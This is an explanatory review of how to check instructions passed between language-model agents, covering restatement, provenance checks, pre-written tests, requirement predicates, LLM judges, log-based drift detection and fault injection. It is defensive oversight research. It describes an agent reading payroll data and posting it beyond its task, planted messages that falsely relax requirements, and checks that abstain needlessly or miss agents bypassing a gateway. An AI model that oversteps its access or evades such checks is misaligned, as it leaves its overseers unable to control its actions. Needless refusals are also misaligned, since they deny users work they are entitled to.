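Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions to confirm they received them. *SCOPE* (2026), which proposes a language model to monitor these readbacks, calls them the traditional safeguard against miscommunication. Repeating the words can reveal an altitude misheard over a noisy radio. Text between agents normally arrives exactly as the sender wrote it, so a word-for-word readback would catch far fewer errors.

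Hospitals use a form of restatement that is closer to what agents need. I-PASS, a programme for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor summarises the case and next steps in their own words, and the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

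*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers nine children's hospital training programmes in the United States and Canada. Researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the I-PASS handoff programme over the next six, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions. The doctors who classified the suspected errors didn't know which period each came from.

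| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, but the small change in unpreventable harm was not statistically significant. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites.

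These numbers can't show how much the synthesis contributed. The hospitals introduced all five parts of the handoff together, along with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, an online module, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Any of these could have reduced errors. The study also had no comparison group that carried on as before, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the synthesis, researchers would need to compare the full programme with an otherwise identical one that leaves it out.

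A later study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), also cannot separate the effect of spoken synthesis from the effects of other improvements. Across 32 hospitals that treated adults or children, the share of observed handoffs with a good spoken synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, but the share with good patient summaries also rose from 39% to 81%, and the share with good contingency plans from 29% to 78%. Harm from poor handoffs fell by 47%, according to surveys of the doctors taking part, who knew about the programme. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that teaches I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and independent statisticians analysed the data.

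I-PASS therefore supports structured handoffs that include a restatement, but it is only indirect evidence that restatement alone helps. It is even weaker evidence about agents, because summarising a case probably helps a tired doctor pay attention and remember it, and a language model may not benefit in the same way.

### What tests with language models have found

Few studies have directly tested restatement between language-model agents. No experiment yet seems to have compared the same handoffs with and without a step in which the receiver restates the task and the sender corrects the restatement.

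The closest test is in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A planner sets subgoals in a game and an actor chooses the moves. Both see the same screen and separately fill in a short form about the situation, such as which objects are present and whether an action is possible. Ordinary code compares the forms. If they conflict, the game pauses while the agents discuss the disputed fields and revise their answers or plans.

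The forms revealed many disagreements that the actor's behaviour didn't. The forms conflicted at least once in 85% of the failed runs examined, and even in 82.9% of runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal it was given. Two copies of the same model also disagreed, at 26.5% of handoffs for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With text in place of screenshots, these rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from reading images.

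Resolving the conflicts raised success on MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, from 38.6% to 54.4% when GPT-5.6 Sol planned and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra acted. It also worked better than having the agents fill in the forms without comparing them. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the agents resolved 98.0% of disagreements when both reconsidered, compared with 37.7% when only the actor did. A sender that finds a disagreement in a restatement should therefore consider that the mistake may be its own.

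The gains were much smaller on ordinary desktop tasks, where the share fully completed rose by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The forms also covered facts about the situation, not the meaning of an instruction. A booking agent that has never seen the approval rule couldn't learn it by looking at the screen again.

Agents can also agree and be wrong. In one *PARLEY* puzzle, a verification tool reported one remaining difference between two grids. Both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

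*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related exchange of plans in the game Minecraft. One agent knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and its partner knows which of them has to make it. The first agent proposes giving its partner planks for the table. If the partner isn't supposed to make the table, it sends back a counterproposal and the first agent revises the plan. Code then checks separately whether both agents kept their agreement and whether they completed the original task, because they can carry out an agreement that gives the job to the wrong agent.

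Such exchanges can be short. Small models trained to use a compact notation for the plan completed as many tasks as they did with free-form messages, and the median time to reach agreement fell by 68.2%. The study didn't measure how many misunderstandings the exchange prevented.

### Tracing a planned action to its source

A checker can also examine the planned action without asking either agent to explain it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which looks for the source of each choice in a tool call in the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the record of earlier calls and their results. It checks only calls to tools that change something, such as one that sends money, and lets searches through.

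It uses a language model to make three checks in order, and blocks the call at the first failure.

1. The tool must suit the current subtask. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.

2. Every value that should come from the context must have a source there. Let a be the set of parameters and their values in the call, q the request, h the record of earlier calls, and E(q, h) the facts and limits these contain. The check requires that

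   for every (p, v) in a, some e in E(q, h) supports the value v for the parameter p.

The value does not have to appear word for word in the request. A payment of $1,700 passes if the request mentions two months' rent at $850 a month, but a payment of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. The values together must also make sense for the subtask.

3. No other action may satisfy the same requirements. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, paying and declining are both possible, so the system blocks either one until somebody clarifies. The model making this check doesn't see the agent's proposed action, which might otherwise bias it.

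In the flight example, "SYD" comes from the contractor's message, but "MEL" and "business class" have no source, so the purchase fails the second check. "Clear the old bookings" would fail the third check if the booking agent could archive, cancel or delete them. The third check searches for alternatives directly, whereas sampling finds them only if the receiver's model sometimes produces them.

She and her colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from two benchmarks, using 11 language models as the checker. The Agent-SafetyBench runs mostly involve requests with missing information, and the WorkBench runs are office tasks. The table compares the system with two single-prompt alternatives, one a question about whether the action is misaligned and the other a question about sources.

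| Average over 11 models | General prompt | Prompt about sources | Three separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking about sources produced most of the improvement in detection, even in a single prompt. Separating the checks mattered more for avoiding interruptions on WorkBench. With GPT-5, a strong model, as the checker, the three checks interrupted 13.2% of successful WorkBench runs, compared with 45.2% for the general prompt, but they missed 7.4% of faulty runs, compared with 2.3%.

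The increase in interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but that comparison had only 34 correct runs. Some interruptions on WorkBench may have been justified, because an agent can guess correctly when a request is unclear.

The system can also approve an action that fits a mistaken plan, because it compares the tool with the agent's own description of its current subtask. In the tests, GPT-5 had to reconstruct these descriptions from the recorded actions, which may have affected the results. The system doesn't check text the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email, and it can accept a wrong value if that value has a source.

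The checker needs to see the user's request as well as the chat agent's message. If it sees only the message, it can't tell that the message left out the approval rule.

### Writing a test along with the task

A sender can also state in advance what would count as a correct result. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, in which a planner divides a task into subtasks and writes tests for each one. Each test is a short Python program if code can check the requirement, and otherwise a written standard for an LLM judge. The agent doing the subtask never sees the overall task, so the tests must cover whatever that task requires of the agent's result.

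If any test fails, the agent tries again with an explanation of the failure, for up to three attempts. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan without tests | Plan with a general LLM check | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
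| Questions about news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The fairest comparison is with the general check, which asks a model whether the result satisfies the subtask's instruction. VeriMAP scored 0.6 to 12.2 points higher. Part of that gain may come from better plans, since writing the tests also changed how the planner divided the work. VeriMAP's advantage over GPT-4.1 working alone was smaller on some benchmarks, and only 0.4 points in competition mathematics. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP did worse on questions about news articles, answering 64.6% correctly, compared with 79.0% for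 the general check and 84.4% for the model alone.

A good test needs enough information from earlier steps, as one mathematics problem shows. The problem asks for a value of x that does not solve an equation for any value of another number, a. An agent found two candidates, 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The general check missed the mistake because it had too little of the earlier work. VeriMAP's planner had given a later step the information from the first one, along with a Python test that exposed the mistake.

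In competition mathematics, VeriMAP gave wrong answers in 58.8% of tasks, and nearly all of them (55.4% of tasks) had passed its tests. These figures don't give the tests' overall detection rate, because retries had already fixed some of the errors the tests caught. The tests were stricter for programs, but they rejected correct work in 18.6% of HumanEval tasks and 21.6% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks.

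A more basic risk is that the planner writes the plan and the test from the same misunderstanding. If it mistakes the contractor for an executive, it may tell the booking agent to find a business-class fare and write a test that requires one. That test would pass the wrong ticket and fail a correct economy ticket. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that weak planners can write poor tests, but they didn't measure how often the plan and the test share a mistake. A team can reduce this risk by having a different model write the tests from the user's original request, without seeing the plan.

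VeriMAP runs its tests after each subtask, which is too late for a non-refundable ticket. A designer can fix this by making the subtask produce a proposed booking and testing the proposal before the purchasing tool runs. The test for the Sydney trip could be as simple as this:

```
assert booking.traveller_type == "contractor"
assert booking.departure_airport == confirmed_airport
assert booking.total_cost <= approved_limit
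assert approval.status == "given"
```

The planner can write these lines before anyone knows the airport or the approved limit. If either is still missing when the test runs, the purchase has to wait.

A simpler version gives the receiver a clear finishing point and exact values. In *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026), a planner that delegates work on a phone might tell the receiver to enter "307.01" as the amount and to stop when the saved expense appears. The receiver chooses among ready-made actions and can't invent another amount. The system completed 96.3% of tasks under a generous time limit, against 92.8% for the next best system, though the study doesn't isolate the effect of these instructions.

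### Choosing between the three methods

| | Restatement | Tracing to a source | Test written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | At least one reply and one comparison | Several model calls for each run | Writing the tests, then running code or an LLM judge |
| Best at finding | Misread terms and assumptions the receiver states | Invented values and unsupported choices | Breaches of requirements the planner foresaw |
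| Likely to miss | Mistakes the sender shares | Wrong values that have a source | Requirements the planner misread or forgot |
| Who must be available | The sender, with its context intact | Nobody, unless the checker blocks an action | The planner at the start, and again if the plan fails |

ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls and about 1.1 US cents per run in the cost tests, compared with 0.3 cents for the general prompt. It took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on a single graphics card. The cost and delay are small for a check before buying a $450 ticket, but they would add up if a team checked thousands of harmless edits. Python tests cost almost nothing to run once the planner has written them.

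Restatement has an advantage in cases like the power cut, where the announcement agent took "stable" to mean "fixed". A provenance check could accept the announcement because the grid agent's message contains the word "stable", which seems to support it. The grid agent would have written a suitable test only if it had foreseen the misunderstanding. But if the announcement agent had first said it was about to tell residents to resume normal use, the grid agent could have stopped it.

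Restatement works only while the sender is available and still has the relevant context. If the chat agent finishes its run before the booking agent finds a fare, a provenance check can still block a purchase that uses an invented airport, and a Python test can still block one that lacks approval. Neither check can supply the missing airport, so the booking has to wait until somebody reaches the contractor.

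## Checking what the receiver did against the instruction

A booking agent can restate its task correctly, give a source for every value and still propose a trip that breaks one of the contractor's conditions. Comparing the whole proposal with her original request before the purchasing tool runs can catch this error. Code can check any requirement written as a predicate, a statement about the result that a program can evaluate as true or false. An LLM judge or a person has to check requirements such as a friendly tone.

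### From the request to a decision

The procedure has six steps.

1. A model lists the requirements in the user's original request and keeps the preferences separate.
2. It copies the words that each requirement comes from. Code removes any item whose quotation does not appear in the request.
3. It writes each requirement as a predicate where possible.
4. Code evaluates every predicate on the complete proposal.
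5. If any predicate is false, the agent gets its proposal back with the broken requirements and has one chance to repair it.
6. Code evaluates every predicate again. If all are true, the system commits, meaning that it carries out the proposal. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it does nothing and reports what failed.

VeriMAP's planner also wrote tests, but it based them on its own plan. Here each predicate stands next to the user's words, so anyone can compare the two. The trip to Sydney might have these:

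```
P1  "book nothing until the budget holder has approved the cost"
    purchase implies (approval == given
                      and total_cost <= approved_amount)

P2  "two nights in a hotel near the venue"
    check_in == arrival_date
    and check_out == arrival_date + 2 days
```

"Purchase implies approval" is false only if there is a purchase without approval, so the agent can search and compare prices freely.

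Suppose the budget holder has approved up to 1,400 Australian dollars. The booking agent proposes a flight that lands late on Monday 13 July and a room from Tuesday to Thursday, for $1,320 in total. P1 is true but P2 is false, because the contractor would have nowhere to sleep on Monday. The agent then moves the start of the stay to Monday, when the hotel charges more, and the total rises to $1,450. Now P2 is true but P1 is false, so the system abstains and sends the budget holder a new quote. If it had rechecked only P2, it would have spent more than she had approved.

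The quotation for P2 supports the two nights, but the contractor never said that the first should be the night she lands. The model sensibly inferred that, but a program that only looks for the quotation can't tell a sensible inference from a bad one.

### What happened when code checked the list

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on 48 invented office requests. Much of the study concerns attackers who alter messages, but one condition has no attacker, so every violation in it is an honest mistake.

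In each task, a team of agents chooses values for three settings. An orchestrator reads the request and writes a handoff, two workers propose values for their own settings, and a merging agent makes the final decision. One request has two rules about computer access. Granting administrator rights requires a security review, and if there is a review, an outside vendor's connection must stay off. The team would prefer the administrator rights and the connection without a review, which would break the first rule. The request also contains irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn rule.

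The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that played every role.

| Handoff and check | Fully correct | Broke a requirement | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured JSON, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured JSON, LLM judge | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Requirement list, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Perfect requirement list, checked by code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

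(JSON is a standard format for data with named fields. In the fourth row, one run also failed because the orchestrator produced no usable list.)

Structure alone did little, since decisions broke a requirement in 27 tasks with JSON and 30 with free text. Adding predicates and a check by code reduced this to 7 tasks. But of the 20 violations that disappeared, 17 were replaced by abstentions, one by the failed run and only two by correct decisions. The merging agent had not become better at the task, since its first proposals broke a requirement in 31 of the 48 tasks, slightly more often than with JSON. The repair round helped somewhat, because at least 6 of the 23 correct decisions must have started as violations.

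### What an abstention costs

A system that refused every request would never break a requirement, so a violation rate means little without the share of tasks completed correctly. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on the cost of each outcome. Let V be the cost of a violation and A the cost of an abstention or a failed run. With JSON and no check, the average cost per task is 0.562V. With the requirement list, it is

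0.146V + 0.375A.

The list is therefore better for Qwen3-8B as long as an abstention does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a violation. For a non-refundable ticket, the list is clearly better, since a wrong ticket costs $450 and a question to the contractor costs about $15. The choice is less clear if an abstention means the fare expires overnight, or if refusals go to an inbox that nobody reads.

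Abstentions also have different causes. With a perfect list and one repair, Qwen3-8B still could not find an acceptable combination of three settings in 39.6% of tasks. A more capable merging agent would fix most of these abstentions, but not those that happen because the list contains a demand the user never made.

### Code against an LLM judge on the same runs

In the table, the LLM judge reduced violations nearly as much as code did, with a difference of two tasks, but the judge's system also completed six fewer tasks correctly. The comparison is not quite fair to either because the handoffs also differed.

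Chen and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge check the same proposals against the same requirement list as the code, and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Among 61 first proposals that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the judge 59.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 34 percentage points. In these runs, an attacker had planted a false message saying that a requirement had changed or was only advisory. The message went to a worker or the merging agent, and neither checker received it.

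The judge also raised more false alarms than the code, with a rate 43 percentage points higher on 28 correct first proposals from runs without an attacker. It used more tokens too. Without an attacker, a task took about 8,500 tokens with JSON and no check, 10,400 with the requirement list and code, and 13,000 with JSON and a judge. The code itself runs in microseconds, and the extra tokens in that setup come from repairs and from including the list in every agent's prompt.

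The judge was fairly weak. It was Qwen3-8B again, with its reasoning mode off, and it had to consider all the requirements at once without seeing the user's request. Chen and colleagues did not try other prompts. A better judge might close much of the gap.

Code makes no mistakes in evaluating a predicate, so it missed 13 of the 61 violations because the lists were wrong.

### When the requirement list is wrong

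When the researchers supplied the correct list themselves, violations fell to zero in every condition, with or without an attacker (last row of the table). This is true almost by definition, since the code then enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring. But it establishes that the remaining violations came from the step where the orchestrator turns the request into a list.

Without an attacker, the orchestrator's lists contained 85.1% of the real requirements. Most of the other errors added requirements instead of omitting them. Of the 139 items that passed the initial checks, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory. Such items mainly cause needless abstentions. If the contractor would like a quiet room but the orchestrator lists it as a requirement, the system will refuse a hotel she would have accepted.

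The quotation check caught few of these errors. It removed three items whose quotations were not in the request, and another check removed seven with invalid predicates. The remaining items had genuine quotations, but many had the wrong status or a predicate that did not match the quoted words.

With two other small models, the list did slightly worse than plain JSON when nobody interfered. Each model attempted 36 tasks.

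| Model | Handoff and check | Correct | Broke a requirement | Abstained | No usable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | JSON, no check | 35 | 1 | 0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | JSON, LLM judge | 36 | 0 | 0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | List, code | 23 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| gemma-4-12b | JSON, no check | 33 | 3 | 0 | – |
| gemma-4-12b | JSON, LLM judge | 33 | 2 | 1 | – |
| gemma-4-12b | List, code | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

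Three more violations out of 36 could easily be chance. The loss of correct decisions is larger, at least for gpt-oss-20b, although three of its eight unusable lists failed because the researchers' program did not recognise a quirk in their format. These two models seldom broke a requirement, so a check could prevent few violations, while errors in the lists made the code enforce the wrong rules. A 12-task trial with OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna had a similar result, with no violations under JSON and one under the list.

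A team should therefore measure how often its agents break requirements before it adds this check. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship model. A flagship would probably break few requirements on tasks this small, so the case for a list would depend on harder tasks with more conditions.

A digital signature on the list lets a receiver detect any later change, but it cannot show that the list was right when the orchestrator signed it.

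### Checking the list before using it

The list is short, so the simplest remedy is to show it to the user. The contractor could read its five requirements in less than a minute and would probably notice that the approval condition was missing. Chen and colleagues recommend this when the stakes are high. They also suggest having a second model extract the requirements separately and comparing the two lists item by item, which works less well if both models misread the same sentence.

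The researchers also tried an automatic check on their recorded runs with signed lists and no attacker. The check searches the request for sentences with words such as "must", "required", "only" and "never". It refuses to proceed if one of these sentences has no matching item in the list, or if an item marked as mandatory quotes a sentence without any such word.

| Model | Violations stopped | Correct decisions lost | Requests refused |
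|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 7 | 4 | 22 of 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 36 |
| gemma-4-12b | 6 of 6 | 0 | 8 of 36 |

Many of the 22 refused Qwen3-8B requests would have ended in an abstention anyway, so the check did less harm than that number suggests. But the word lists came partly from sentences that the researchers' own program had generated, and real users write less predictably. The contractor's "book nothing until the budget holder has approved the cost" contains none of the listed words, so the check would reject a list that included her condition and would not detect its omission.

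### Requirements that code cannot decide

The predicates in this study compare whole numbers, and Chen and colleagues note that business requirements often can't take this form. Suppose the contractor asks the chat agent to send the budget holder a short, friendly email about the cost, containing "only what she needs to decide". Code can check part of this request, and part of the requirement for the hotel's location.

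| What the contractor wants | What code can check | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel near the venue | The walking distance is below an agreed limit | Whether the walk is reasonable late at night |
| A short, friendly email | It has at most 100 words | Whether it sounds friendly |
| Only what the budget holder needs | The price and refund terms are there | Whether everything else is relevant |

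Separating the two parts leaves less for the LLM judge to get wrong, but the limits still need a source. If the orchestrator decides by itself that "near" means two kilometres, the predicate contains an unstated default.

For the rest, the judge needs the user's original request, one requirement to consider and an instruction to give evidence. A prompt for the third row could look like this:

```
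Original request:  [the contractor's messages, unchanged]
Result to check:   [the draft email]
Requirement:       "only what she needs to decide"

Quote every passage that bears on this requirement and
explain how. Then answer "met", "not met" or "cannot tell".
```

As with the earlier checks, the judge gets the original request in case the chat agent's own message already contains the mistake.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, measured the effect of the other two instructions. They collected 3,486 cases in which a judge decides whether a response meets a single requirement. The scores below come from a sample of these cases. Each score is the average of the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing would score 50%.

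| How the judge worked | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All requirements at once, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One requirement at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One requirement at a time, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Giving reasons before the verdict added 7 to 9 points, and asking about one requirement at a time added 7 to 12. Even the best combination was wrong in nearly a fifth of cases. The exact error rates are uncertain because other models supplied the reference answers, which agreed with people's in 85% of 160 sampled cases. The cases don't include instructions to agents.

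### Is it worth asking about each requirement separately?

The case for separate questions is weaker with newer judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared asking separate questions with judging everything at once, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had rated, including student essays and chatbot replies. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference in accuracy, and two of those favoured judging everything at once. Separate questions cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini.

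A judge can be equally accurate when it checks requirements one at a time or all together, yet give different verdicts. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against up to ten requirements each, first one at a time and then all together. It gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the requirements, but all the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. Repeating an identical test changed at most 2% of verdicts, so most of the changes came from the presence of the other requirements. Changing the order of the requirements could also reverse a verdict.

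A verdict on the email's tone can therefore depend on whether the judge is also considering the price. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, gives two more reasons to ask the questions separately. A good impression on one point is less likely to influence the others, and a team can find out which requirements its judge handles badly. The extra cost is easy to justify for a few requirements where a mistake would be serious, but a recent model can probably judge a long list of minor ones together.

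Accuracy also varies with the type of requirement. In Pan and colleagues' tests of four judges, accuracy on tone ranged from 79.0% to 87.0%, about the same as for requirements in general. Accuracy on whether a response kept to its topic ranged from 72.9% to 83.5% and was below the overall average for three of the four judges. Relevance may be harder to judge because it depends on what the reader needs, which the text doesn't show.

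### Making the judge show its evidence

If a judge has to quote the passage behind its verdict, people and programs can check the quote. RULERS, a scoring system presented in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), takes this approach. It requires auditable evidence for every score, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Code can confirm that the quoted passage appears in the email, but not that it supports the verdict.

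It is harder to require evidence from the judge when the problem is an omission. If the email doesn't mention that the fare is non-refundable, the judge has no sentence to quote from it. The judge can instead quote the part of the request that makes the refund terms necessary and report that it found nothing about them in the email. A word search can partly confirm that they are missing.

Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers without explaining them, and looked at the errors it made with high confidence. The three LLM judges came from different companies, but 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases gave the same wrong answer as Jev. The figure would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. The middle verdict of several judges was never clearly more accurate than the best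 judge's alone. Some of Jev's "errors" may be disagreements about how strictly to apply a standard, since human raters disagreed on many of the same cases. Either way, agreement between two models is weak evidence that the email is fine, and a person should read it if the tone is important.

### Noticing drift from the logs

Predicates and judges cover only the requirements that somebody has written down. For example, nobody would think to tell a booking agent to stay out of the salary records. If the agent opens them, its proposed trip may still pass every check, but the system's logs can show that the agent went beyond its task.

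*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes how to detect when a delegated task drifts, without reading any prompts or documents. Each time an agent uses a tool, the system records the kind of tool, the action (such as read, write or share), the kind of data, and how sensitive the data is. The task's envelope is the set of all combinations of these facts that have occurred during the task. A task drifts if its envelope grows in a way that matters, such as by including more sensitive data or a first attempt to share something, without anyone having approved a wider task.

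In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's sales for the fourth quarter. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, both plausible steps for this task. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. The agent may have had permission for each step, but the last two don't fit the task.

For the trip to Sydney, the log might look like this:

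| Tool | Action | Data | Sensitivity | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline website | Read | Fares | Public | Part of the normal envelope |
| Hotel website | Read | Room prices | Public | Part of the normal envelope |
| Staff directory | Read | Job type | Internal | Part of the normal envelope |
| Payroll system | Read | Salaries | Confidential | Yes, raise an alarm |
| Payment tool | Invoke | Purchase | Internal | Yes, look for an approval |

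The method depends on knowing which task each action belongs to, and ordinary logs don't record this. If the booking agent is arranging two trips at once, its actions are mixed in the log. An investigator could sort them by tool or by technical session and get two different, equally plausible histories. Mishra and Sharad prove that no analysis of such a log can always recover the right history, because different divisions of the work can produce identical entries.

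One solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools that attaches a task number to every action as it happens. When an agent delegates part of the work, the gateway links the new task number to the old one, so a hotel agent's actions still count towards the contractor's trip. In simulated work with parallel subtasks or many retries, sorting the log by technical session recovered a median of only 4% to 6% of a task's actions. Sorting it by task number recovers all of the task's actions that go through the gateway.

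In a small trial, the extra records took up only 247 bytes per log entry and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Searching for drift took two operations, compared with 7 to 11 in ordinary logs. The records don't cover agents that reach a tool without going through the gateway.

The drift detector is only a sketch. It treats the early part of a task as normal and raises an alarm when a risky new combination of actions appears without an approval. Mishra and Sharad's experiments measured how well the records group actions together and how much overhead they add, but not how often the detector would be right. If the agent opened the salary records in its first minute, the detector would treat that access as normal. It would also raise false alarms on the many legitimate tasks that begin with reading and end with writing or paying. A team could avoid both problems by using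 the instruction to define what counts as normal, for example through the "allowed now" line in the contractor's restriction record.

The detector as sketched would also accept an approval recorded after the new action, but the budget holder has to approve the trip before anyone pays for it.

When an alarm goes off, a person has to look at the run to find out why the envelope grew. The agent may have misunderstood its instruction, found a sensible but unforeseen way to do the job, or followed a malicious document. A mistake that uses the expected tools and data can't be detected from the logs. Buying a ticket from the wrong airport involves the same airline website, kind of purchase and payment tool as buying one from the right airport, so only a check of the ticket's contents would catch the mistake.

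## Measuring whether the checks work

Nobody has measured how often the drift detector would be right, and a team needs to know this about any check it installs. The team can estimate the rate by running the check on handoffs whose faults are already known, then running the same handoffs with the check off and comparing the results.

### Inserting known faults

Fault injection means damaging a working system on purpose to see how it responds. For handoffs, the tester takes messages from successful runs, changes one thing in each and lets the run continue. In the Sydney case, the tester could delete the approval condition, replace the contractor's airport with the head office's, or change "cancel the old bookings" to "clear the old bookings". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends altering correct outputs in this way and using MAST's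 14 failure modes as a list of faults to cover.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inserted 15 types of fault at three places.

| Where the fault goes in | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request or an agent's role | "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately" |
| Agent's output | The content, before the receiver gets it | A plan loses one of its constraints |
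| Message routing | The recipients or the number of copies | The receiver gets the same message many times |

The tests covered three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs, Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and Camel shops on a simulated website. The robustness score is the percentage of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it also solves when there is a fault.

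Vague or contradictory requests did far more damage than duplicated or misdirected messages. MetaGPT's robustness score was at most 13.7% when requests were vague or contradictory. It was above 93% when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because MetaGPT's code filters out stray messages. When critical information was missing, MetaGPT still scored above 90% because its agents could look for it in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, scored about 67%.

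Each task ran only once per condition, which makes some of these scores too low. In runs without faults, Camel with GPT-5 solved 37.8% of its tasks. If luck alone decided which tasks it solved, a second run without faults would solve only about 38% of the tasks that succeeded the first time. Luck surely explains only part of the result, but a tester needs that second run to know how much.

The tester should also confirm that each fault reached the receiver. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, scheduled 16,200 runs with communication faults and excluded 318 in which the fault never took effect. A test that only deletes whole messages would make a check look better than it is. In the same study, when the message carrying the evidence for the final decision disappeared completely, every resulting failure gave an immediate signal. When the message arrived readable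 but missing some required content, 76.2% of the failures gave none.

Inserted faults can also be unrealistically easy to find, as the word-counting classifier showed. A good test set includes natural faults from the team's own audit, even if there are only a few dozen.

### Running each handoff with and without the check

The tester saves the state of the run just before the handoff and continues it in four ways.

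| | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Normal success rate | False alarms and the harm they do |
| Faulty message | Damage from the fault | Damage that remains |

Each version needs several runs, as in an audit. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching logs of the normal and damaged runs, but users must compare them by hand.

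Success with the original, fault-free messages shows how much improvement a check can make. Zhou and colleagues tested a check that looks for required evidence and fetches a fresh copy if any is missing. On tasks from a simulated Reddit site, the success rate was 77.8% with the original messages and 44.4% when content was missing. The check raised it back to 77.8%, so it undid all the measurable damage, and the remaining failures had other causes.

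The tester should also damage the sources the check relies on. In a related experiment with agents in a single chain, the protected system succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first message, but failed in all 18 when the same fault also affected the replacement message. A check that compares the booking with the contractor's saved request would fail in the same way if the saved copy lacked her approval condition.

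Comparing results in pairs also shows whether a difference could be due to chance. With DeepSeek, BRIDGE turned 16 Silo-Bench failures into successes and 5 successes into failures. If BRIDGE had no effect, each of these 21 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur 2.7% of the time. With only 10 changed tasks, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time, so a check that rarely changes the outcome needs to be tested on many tasks.

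No single measure is enough, because a bad check can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | A bad check that would do well on it |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Lets agents break restrictions to finish |
| Violations | Refuses every action |
| Abstentions | Never stops anything |
| Questions asked | Guesses every missing value |
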